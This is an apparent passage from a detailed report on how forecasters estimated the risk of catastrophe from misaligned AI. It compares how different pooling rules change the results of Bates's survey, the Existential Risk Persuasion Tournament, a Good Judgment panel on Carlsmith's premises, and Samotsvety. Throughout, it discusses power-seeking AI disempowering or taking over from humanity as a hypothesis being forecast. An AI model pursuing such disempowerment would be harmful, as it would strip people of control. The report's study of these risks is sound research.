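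The reader who proposed the test said the correlations should be kept if they reflect how the steps are related in the world, and scrambled if they reflect errors of reasoning. The defender of geometric pooling in the other thread thought the independence assumption was the essay's core problem, and would have pooled the forecasters' totals by the geometric mean of odds. For this survey that gives 2.3%, still below the Future Fund's 3% threshold. An arithmetic mean of the same totals gives 17.3%, close to the fund's own estimate of 15%.

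### The robustness checks

Bates repeated the method on the 14 experts' answers and on those of Carlsmith's reviewers, with the reviewers' timelines premise set to 100% and their other odds multiplied by 1.5. In both cases, 35–40% of synthetic estimates were below 3%, compared with about half for the full survey. He called the 1.5 multiplier ad hoc and said he chose it because it reproduced the fund's overall figure. The reviewers' unadjusted answers also gave many more low-risk worlds than high-risk ones. These checks show that the lopsided distribution is not peculiar to his respondents. But multiplying any group's widely spread answers in this way would produce one, so the checks give little help in deciding which average to report.

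Bates also tested his spreadsheet by varying each of Carlsmith's own six estimates by up to 1% and resampling them. The result was almost the same as Carlsmith's point estimate, as it should be with so little uncertainty in the inputs.

The last check addressed the worry that adding premises can push any total down. Bates merged two pairs of premises that might be redundant, multiplying each respondent's answers within the pair, and resampled the four premises that remained. The share of very low-risk worlds fell somewhat, and the geometric mean of odds barely moved. He took this as a sign that the details of Carlsmith's chain don't determine the result. But the geometric mean could hardly have moved, because the average logarithm of the product is the same whether two answers are multiplied before or after they are drawn. A useful version of the check would have asked respondents to estimate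 the premises of a shorter chain.

The check also could not test the direction of the chain. A commenter repeated Soares's complaint about lists of things that must all go wrong, and argued that a survey worsens the bias such lists introduce, because one careful author can guard against it but a large group will include people who don't. The commenter wanted several argument structures, weighted by how plausible people found them.

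Bates replied that he did not use the terms "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" as a modeller, and that people who thought Carlsmith's structure wrong should publish their own with numbers. He agreed that his claims had been too broad and narrowed them to catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Another reader doubted that any arithmetic mattered as much as the choice of respondents. In a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest of the 44 answers was 1.9%, above Bates's 1.6%, and the middle of the group was between 20% and 40%.

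### The second essay and the contest

FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the Future Fund could finish its contest. Open Philanthropy ran its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, and Bates entered a second essay there, about the model's structure. Carlsmith's chain of premises doesn't account for when events happen. Bates considered three possible events and counted only the one that happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment complete enough to end the danger, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic.

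Bates reused the 2022 survey, which had also asked for dates. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only those medians, alignment is solved just too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe, and using only the medians discards their answers. Bates drew dates at random from the survey thousands of times and recorded which came first. This lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The risk was about half as large if AGI arrived in 2070 as if it arrived in 2024.

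Some of that fall is not reassuring, because in some of the races another disaster comes first. The model also treats alignment as a single event that removes the risk entirely, which Bates acknowledged was crude. A random draw can pair one respondent's date for catastrophe with another's date for alignment, the same mixing of respondents that caused problems in the first essay.

Bates's second model starts from 9.8% and does not use the 1.6%. He fixed each probability at its arithmetic mean so that any change would come from the model's structure, and he wrote that the community believed there was a 9.7% risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. A few months earlier, his critics had asked him to put that figure in the headline.

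Open Philanthropy gave *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* a third prize in 2023, but said that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The published prize copy still opens with the 1.6% figure.

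## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022–2025

Bates asked his respondents to estimate six premises and give an overall answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a longer exercise in the same year, left out the premises. Its 169 participants directly estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons and other causes would kill a tenth of humanity or nearly all of it, and they debated those estimates for four months. With no premises to multiply, nobody had to choose between pooling the premises and pooling the results. The choice of pooling rule still makes a large difference. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the same answers give anything from about 0.2% to more than 4%.

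### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work produced the idea of a superforecaster. The recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised to team superforecasters with subject experts and asked applicants for their views on existential risk.

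Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But in her tables, 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two figures are probably swapped. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Participants began alone and moved through four stages, ending in merged teams. They could revise their estimates along the way and had to write down their reasons. They stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

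In the main questions about AI, participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. Participants answered separate questions about the total risk from all causes.

A tournament cannot pay forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say,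 and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* in Astral Codex Ten, most of the money went to people who did this well, persuaded others, or correctly forecast smaller events on the way to a disaster.

Under reciprocal scoring, a person's score depends only on their guesses about the rest of the panel. This rewards people for understanding the other panelists but gives them no direct reason to state their own views accurately.

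### The medians

The institute reported the middle answer in each group.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability estimates for 2100 are nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For extinction by 2030, the experts' estimate is 200 times as high, though both are tiny.

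According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median superforecaster put the risk from all causes by 2100 at 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The median expert across all fields gave 20% and 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

These figures are hard to compare with Carlsmith's. His definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose power, which the tournament's extinction question excludes. Hadshar compares the tournament's catastrophe medians with 14% by 2070, the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his first four premises. But the fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, and a disaster could do that much damage while killing far fewer than 800 million people.

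The teams' written reasons reflect the gap in definitions. One common argument against extinction was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little to gain from hunting them down. That is a good reason to doubt that AI would reduce humanity to 5,000 people, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI could take control of the world from everyone else.

Hadshar sorted the teams' arguments under six headings: whether advanced AI will arrive in time, whether it would have the means to kill that many people, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems. Several of these come close to Carlsmith's premises. The teams debated them without attaching probabilities, so although the tournament measured the disagreement between its two groups very precisely,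 it didn't show which step caused that disagreement. A few participants did calculate their answers by putting their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain of premises, and one of them estimated that about an eighth of the team did this.

### Other ways to pool the same answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised forecasts and the code that reproduces its results, so anyone can combine the forecasts by a different rule. Of the 163 answers on extinction from AI by 2100, seven are exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters.

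Among the other 156, the middle 90% of estimates range from about one in a million to 37%. The table pools the estimates in several ways. The figures for the whole panel were calculated for this report from summary statistics of the published data, and the four group medians come from the institute.

| Who | Rule | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | Median | 0.38% |
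| 29 AI experts | Median | 3% |
| All 156 who gave a figure above zero | Median | 1.0% |
| The same 156 | Arithmetic mean | Between about 4% and 9% |
| The same 156 | Geometric mean of odds | About 0.4% |
| All 163, counting each zero as the lowest other answer | Geometric mean of odds | About 0.2% |
| 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | Median | 0.088% |
| 5 AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | Median | 0.24% |

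The arithmetic mean appears as a range because the available averages are of yearly risks. Converting each answer into a constant yearly chance over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 gives a mean of 0.12% a year, which compounds to 8.9%. This overstates the mean of the original answers, for much the same reason that the order of pooling matters in a chain. If one answer were 92%, the panel's highest, and another were zero, their mean would be 46%, but averaging their yearly rates and then compounding would give 71%. The spread of the yearly figures places the true mean between about 4% and 9%. The conversion hardly changes the other rows.

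Even the bottom of that range is about nine times the geometric mean of odds. Roughly eight people answered 37% or more, and their answers alone add about 1.9 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, nearly twice the whole panel's median. The effect is more extreme for 2030, where one superforecaster put extinction from AI at 21.9% in the first stage. In a group of 88, that answer adds 0.25 percentage points to a mean, about 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%.

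The zeros cause the opposite problem, because anyone taking the geometric mean of odds has to drop or replace them. The lowest answer above zero was one in 100 billion. Substituting it for the seven zeros cuts the pooled figure by more than half, although no one can tell from the data whether those seven people meant one in 100 billion, one in a million or truly never. The median hardly changes, because adding seven people at the bottom moves the middle by only three or four places.

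The institute's pooling software, documented in *Package {aggutils}*, offers further rules, including a trimmed mean that averages only the forecasts inside the shortest interval containing, say, 90% of them. Most answers on this panel are crowded near zero, with a long tail above, so that interval starts at the bottom and cuts off only the highest answers. The rule would therefore remove nearly all of the answers that make the arithmetic mean large and none of those that make the geometric mean small.

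Another rule in the package takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and then "extremizes" the result by pushing it further from 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would turn 0.4% into about 0.03%. The usual justification is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so a group that pools separate evidence should be more confident than its members. Extremizing seems a bad idea here because the participants had read the same background material and one another's reasons, and it is far from clear that they hedged too much on an event with no precedents.

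Median pooling is a reasonable default for data this lopsided. What it costs is any information about the tail.

The last two rows of the table pool only the people who were best at predicting what others would say, and the experts' row includes only five people. Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. For extinction, the estimate from the top fifth of superforecasters was less than a quarter of their group's median. If skill at predicting a panel's answers carries over to forecasting the distant future, those lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar mentions evidence that it carries over to short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true of long-range ones. She also suggests that superforecasters may have scored better because they knew one another's views. They predicted experts' answers no better than the experts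 did, and their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

All of these gaps are small compared with the effect of changing the question's wording. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median answer on extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the form asked for odds and gave different examples of small probabilities. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but the institute had not tested it. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have made answers vary less among people who had no firm number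 in mind.

### Do the medians fit together?

A single coherent forecaster's risk estimates for each cause should add up to roughly their estimate of the total risk. Here are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, with the sums recalculated.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
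| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Median answer for all causes together | 9.05% | 1% |

For catastrophe the fit is good. For extinction the listed causes supply less than half of the total.

Some of the shortfall may be real, because the total covers dangers that had no separate question. The pathogen figures also come from a different survey, which the institute ran only once, after the tournament ended and without discussion, because its funders worried about spreading hazardous information.

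The median forecasts for individual causes need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each give 3% to a different one of three possible causes of extinction and 0.1% to the other two. Each forecaster's total is 3.2%, but the median for each cause is 0.1%, so the medians sum to 0.3%.

The medians would add up exactly if the forecasters ranked in the same order on every cause, because the same person would then be in the middle each time. This was partly true in the tournament, where people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. So the example probably overstates how much of the gap comes from using medians, and the rest must come from missing causes or from people whose own numbers don't add up. Summing each forecaster's answers in the public data would separate the effect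 of medians from the rest.

The other check is closer to a premise chain. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered a survey that did not reward accuracy. Hadshar and the institute published the answers on the arrival of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy to a comparable degree. Other answers concerned the chance of extinction if AGI arrives.

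| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Human extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Product of the two rows above (new arithmetic) | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, asked outright in the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |

The last row differs from the medians given earlier because it covers only people who also answered the survey. In both groups, the product is about 60% of the direct estimate. The rest must come from scenarios without AGI by 2070, which implies a risk in those scenarios of about 0.1% for the superforecasters and 1% for the experts. Those risks are quite believable because AGI could still arrive in the last thirty years of the century, so each group's product and direct estimate appear consistent.

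But this test is weaker than it looks. A product of medians can be above or below the median of the products, as the earlier examples showed. The conditional question also covered extinction from any cause, while the direct question covered only extinction caused by AI. And the result depends heavily on what counts as AGI. In the tournament, the superforecasters who took the question gave a median probability of about 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 75% that he would by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives 42% by 2070, and multiplying that by the same 1% gives 0.42%, nearly twice the direct estimate.

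The survey also asked about transformative AI, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in one year. The median superforecaster gave this about a 4% chance by 2070, less than a third of the chance for AGI, yet put the risk of extinction after either event at 1%. Round answers like these are a poor basis for multiplication, because a forecaster who rounds 0.6% up to 1% raises the product by two-thirds.

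### Four months of argument

The participants did not talk each other into agreement. The institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though there was money for persuading others. If they had agreed, the choice of pooling rule would hardly matter, since the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all the same when everyone gives the same estimate.

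Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither specialists nor generalists changed the other side's views much. They call this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think when an embarrassing score is less likely. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but ordinary short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts fits the confirmation-seeking explanation, but it would also fit a group that believes the danger will arrive late.

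Participants also described thin discussion, which took place in written comment threads, as an obstacle. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. That participant's team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted to hold calls to examine the assumptions behind people's numbers, and doubted that questions this complex could be discussed well in comment threads.

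The tournament spread participants' effort over 59 questions. Organisers asked them to concentrate on at least 15 and to look at more if they could. One superforecaster thought the discussion had reached steeply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, and would have preferred to spend the time on the few points that divided people, such as when AGI would become dangerous. One participant estimated that only a third of the group joined the discussion. Other participants saw forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

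It is hard to know how typical these complaints are, since people who were satisfied had less reason to write about the experience. But they raise the possibility that on many questions the two groups did not hear each other's best arguments, which weakens the natural reading that they heard them and remained unconvinced. Answers as careless as the impossible ones are another reason to use the median, because a careless answer moves the median no further than a careful one on the same side of it.

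Despite all this, both groups gave AI the largest share of any risk when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century. In the survey after the tournament, they ranked nuclear weapons first when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. The most likely explanation is that they thought AI was neglected, so an extra dollar would do more there.

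### Who the experts were

The tournament's experts were volunteers, and the institute warns in its full report that they don't represent their fields. The organisers had advertised on the effective altruism movement's forum, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction from AI is much more common in that movement than among AI researchers at large. The experts did have relevant credentials, since two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements.

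Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to drop out (about 51% against 19%). A commenter on the announcement suggested that entering a tournament fits how superforecasters already see themselves but is a strange thing for an expert to do, so the experts who signed up may be unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction. An effect in that direction is plausible, but nobody has measured it. A personality test could have checked for it.

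Selection may also have affected the superforecasters. The institute describes them as people with good records in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, the research programme in which Tetlock's team first identified superforecasters. One participant who had signed up through a blog believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster without any such record, and another thought the selection had been loose, though neither could see the files.

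So the gap between 12% and 2% doesn't show how AI researchers in general differ from good forecasters. The AI expert median is based on 30 volunteers and could change a lot if the next 30 came from somewhere else.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked in time to settle any of this, but some of its questions had earlier dates. In 2025 the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by the middle of that year. The results for AI were lopsided. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the actual outcomes.

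| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

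Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, which might justify giving the experts more weight in a pool. Treating the four results as independent evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that is far too strong because all four reflect the same surprise, that progress was faster than expected. Counting them as a single surprise and comparing the two averages gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. The pooled probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 1.7% if the two groups' medians are weighted equally, 2.3% if the experts are favoured by 2.5 to 1, and 3.0% if they are favoured by 65 to 1.

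The errors were different on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

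Individual forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how large a long-term risk they expected, from AI or anything else. Pooling extinction estimates from only the forecasters who scored best in 2025 would therefore give roughly the same median as pooling everyone's.

Another reason for caution is that the resolved questions test how fast AI improves, while much of the disagreement about extinction concerns what happens afterwards. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and, assuming AGI arrives, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. If they were wrong only about the pace, they can correct the error by raising the first estimate, but even raising it to 100% would leave their estimate of extinction at 1%. The AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption, and benchmark results do not bear on that difference.

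The scores support the institute's decision to take the median of the participants' forecasts, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. But the pooled forecasts did only slightly better than assuming that nothing would change, and no better than extending the current trend. Individual participants did worse than both of these simple methods, although they easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

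The next questions come due in 2030. The groups differ more sharply on the one about Bostrom and AGI than on most, with superforecasters at 1% and AI experts at 9%. It will not test the 2022 groups' current views, which have changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its newer panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

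## Superforecasters and the Samotsvety team on Carlsmith's report, 2022–2023

The tournament's participants argued over the steps to an AI catastrophe without putting a number on each one. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, another group of superforecasters working for Good Judgment estimated a probability for every premise in Carlsmith's argument. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of Tetlock's research and sells superforecasters' predictions. The FTX Future Fund had prompted the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract, which also paid for forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end or permanently curtail humanity's future.

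Twenty-one superforecasters first answered the questions alone. The published spreadsheet lists ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last update and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

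| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column (new arithmetic) | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

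In May 2023 the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. These differences nearly cancel out over the first four premises. The superforecasters' medians imply a 10% chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's numbers imply 13.5%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about whether such damage would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put that chance at 38%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

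In the last two rows, the product of the medians fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value between the two dates, while the median overall answer more than tripled. The panel's membership also changed, and the spreadsheet gives only medians for May 2023, so nobody can separate the effect of forecasters changing their minds from the effect of new forecasters joining.

In September 2022, nine forecasters put the catastrophe premise at 95% or more, seven put it at 20% or less, and only four were in between. Just six more answers of 20% or less would have lowered the median from 76.5% to 35%. The median was 20% among the AI experts and about 97% among the non-experts. Forecasters might have given low answers because they thought life under AI rule could turn out well, or because they misread the question, as Carlsmith suspected one of his earlier anonymous reviewers had done.

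### Why the medians overshot and then undershot

In September 2022, only three of the twenty forecasters with complete answers gave estimates that multiplied to more than 0.9%. The product of the medians was too high for the same reason as with Carlsmith's reviewers. Fifteen of the 21 superforecasters gave at least one premise a probability of 10% or less, but no single premise got such a low estimate from a majority.

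In May 2023 the product was too low by a factor of five, which that mechanism can't cause. As the three-forecaster example at the start showed, the product can be too low, for instance when most people answer at or above the median on every premise. The published medians don't show which answers came from the same person, so nobody can tell whether that happened here.

A second possible cause in the May figures is that people stopped calculating their overall answer from their premises. The five medians up to disempowerment multiply to 0.52%, so even if everyone were certain that disempowerment is a catastrophe, the product would be about half of the stated 1%. To reach 1% with the other medians unchanged, the median for disempowerment would have to be 24% instead of 5%. Rounding probably plays some part too, since 1% is an obvious choice for someone who thinks the risk is small but not negligible.

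Carlsmith mentioned the mismatch in a footnote and reported the 1%. That seems the better choice, because 1% is at least the median of the forecasters' answers to the overall question, while 0.2% is the product of six medians that may come from six different people.

### Totals that don't match their premises

The September spreadsheet has a row for each forecaster, so anyone can check each forecaster's total against the product of their premise probabilities. Eighteen of the 21 gave a numerical total, and 13 of those totals match the product, allowing for rounding. The five that don't match are listed below.

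| Forecaster | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product of all six premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert #9 | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI Expert #10 | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert #1 | 50% | 20% | 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert #6 | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% |

AI Expert #4's total is 700 times the product of the premises. The forecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% for the total, which make more sense as overall probabilities than as conditional ones. If the forecaster meant a 7% overall chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 5% overall chance of disempowerment, the conditional answers should have been about 21% and 71%, because the earlier premises multiply to 34%. If disempowerment is also nearly always a catastrophe, the total comes to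 5%. Giving overall probabilities in place of conditional ones would be the same error as in the cricket example. The numbers fit this reading well but don't prove it.

AI Expert #9's stated total of 15% equals their answer on disempowerment, so they too may have given an overall probability for that question. But their 10% answer on catastrophe would then be hard to explain.

Carlsmith built AI Expert #10's row by averaging two sets of answers, which can explain only part of the gap between the product of the row's premise estimates and its stated total of 0.1%. For any two sets of answers with those averages, the average of their products would be at most about 0.03%.

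The superforecasters' form had one question that the 2021 reviewers' form lacked. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying their own premises gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction. The spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but the totals suggest that most of the panel either saw no conflict or simply multiplied. Five gave a total that differed from their product, four higher and one lower. The critics would expect that pattern, but the question was not a neutral test because it had just told people that multiplying a chain of premises produces low numbers.

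### Carlsmith's edits

Carlsmith changed some of the data before publishing it. AI Expert #10 had answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". This was distorting the medians, so Carlsmith averaged each pair of answers. Non-expert #8's answers to several questions were originally recorded as 0.01%. Carlsmith thought the written review supported different entries and replaced them with "No answer", "Less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%".

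The spreadsheet's medians skip any cell that is not a number, so replacing a number with words can change them. Restoring the four entries to 0.01% would lower the median for disempowerment from 13.5% to 12%, the median for catastrophe from 76.5% to 75%, and the overall median from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median for alignment difficulty would not change. Keeping AI Expert #10's two sets of estimates as separate rows would also have lowered the overall median to about 0.2%, since both totals must have been in the lower half of the panel.

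Two other forecasters did not give a single number for their totals, writing "Less than 1%" and "20% or around 0%". Depending on what they and Non-expert #8 meant, the median of all 21 totals is either 0.2% or 0.3%. The edits were reasonable, and their effect is small in absolute terms but about a third of the headline figure.

### Other rules for the September answers

The choice of rule matters much more than the edits. All of these figures are new calculations from the spreadsheet.

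| What is pooled | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 numerical totals | Arithmetic mean | 2.6% |
| 20 forecasters' own products | Arithmetic mean | 1.5% |
| Answers to each premise, then multiplied | Median | 0.9% |
| The same 20 forecasters' answers to each premise, then multiplied | Arithmetic mean | 0.9% |
| 18 numerical totals | Median | 0.3% |
| 20 forecasters' own products | Median | 0.14% |
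| 19 of those products, without AI Expert #2's zero | Geometric mean of odds | 0.05% |

The highest figure is more than fifty times the lowest, compared with about eight times for Carlsmith's nine reviewers. The superforecasters' answers were more spread out on the low side. Three AI experts' totals were zero, about 1 in 50 million and about 1 in 11 million. Non-expert #6 and AI Expert #3 together account for 80% of the mean of the products, which would be 0.3% without them.

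All seven figures are below Carlsmith's 5%, so this panel was less worried than he was whichever pooling rule is used. Whether his reviewers were more or less worried than he was depends on the rule.

### The same panel on AGI

Good Judgment also asked the panel about AGI directly. The May 2023 medians were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

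Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, against 1% for Carlsmith's six premises. The deadline for the AGI question is 130 years later than Carlsmith's. The panel thinks that if AGI arrives by 2070, it will probably arrive after 2043, which leaves few years for it to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline. A risk of 1% by 2070 and another 1.4% from the same systems afterwards is plausible. If the risk by 2070 were 0.2%, more than nine-tenths of the total would have to come later, which is possible but less plausible. The AGI question also doesn't depend on a chain of premises, so it includes routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's six steps leave out.

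The timing answers are harder to reconcile. The panel gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 90% chance of strong incentives to build them, or 72% for both, but it gave only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith accepted that these answers are compatible, since the thresholds differ, but left open whether that difference justifies so large a gap. This affects the comparison, because if the forecasters think of APS systems as much weaker than AGI, their 5% for disempowerment is partly a judgement that such systems would be too weak to take over.

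### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith said he had lowered his estimate somewhat, and he gave three reasons for not lowering it heavily. The arguments in the written reviews had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers when their reasons did not persuade him, particularly on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

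The last of these is sound but limited, as Carlsmith himself said. If higher numbers from the panel would have raised his estimate, then lower numbers must reduce it, by an amount that depends on how surprised he was. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks it 80% likely that a panel will come in lower than that, and would move to 14% if it did not. Then the lower result must bring their estimate down to 9%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. Carlsmith had not written down a forecast in advance but thought he would have expected the panel to be lower, so a small reduction is consistent with this reasoning.

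Carlsmith's doubt about deferring to the forecasters is strongest on the premises where they disagree with him, because nobody has a track record on questions like whether a trillion-dollar AI accident leads to the loss of all human control. He added that he was even less inclined to defer on the catastrophe premise, since it is substantially a matter of ethics. Replacing the panel's 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of the May medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his original figure.

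Carlsmith conceded most to the argument about weights. Two people can agree on which considerations matter and still disagree about how much each one counts. He thought good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in this weighing, even though it is the hardest thing to show in a written review. If so, an unpersuasive review is weaker evidence against the forecaster's numbers than it seems. Carlsmith also said that the result, together with other outside evidence such as the tournament and financial markets' apparent lack of concern about explosive AI-driven growth, had made him more sceptical of his own view.

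### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, discussed the same report section by section over a few weekly meetings and gave much higher estimates than Carlsmith. Most members had at least read it, although some who were short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a talk. Almost all of them seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. Lifland, who ran the exercise, had expected a lot of scepticism.

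In September 2022 he surveyed eleven members on five questions, three of which came from the FTX Foundation. None of the questions split the risk into premises, so all the answers are direct estimates.

| Question | Pooled, all 11 | Pooled, 5 members who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Lowest and highest answers of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% and 91.5% |
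| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% and 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% and 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% and 80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45% and 99.5% |

Lifland pooled the answers to each question with the same trimmed geometric mean of odds as in the team's nuclear forecast. He published the pooled figures and the highest and lowest answers, but not all eleven answers. Restoring the two answers that trimming dropped would raise the takeover figure from 25% to about 27%, and the figure for catastrophe given AGI from 38% to about 42%. Trimming makes little difference here because the two extremes are almost equally far from the middle in odds and nearly cancel.

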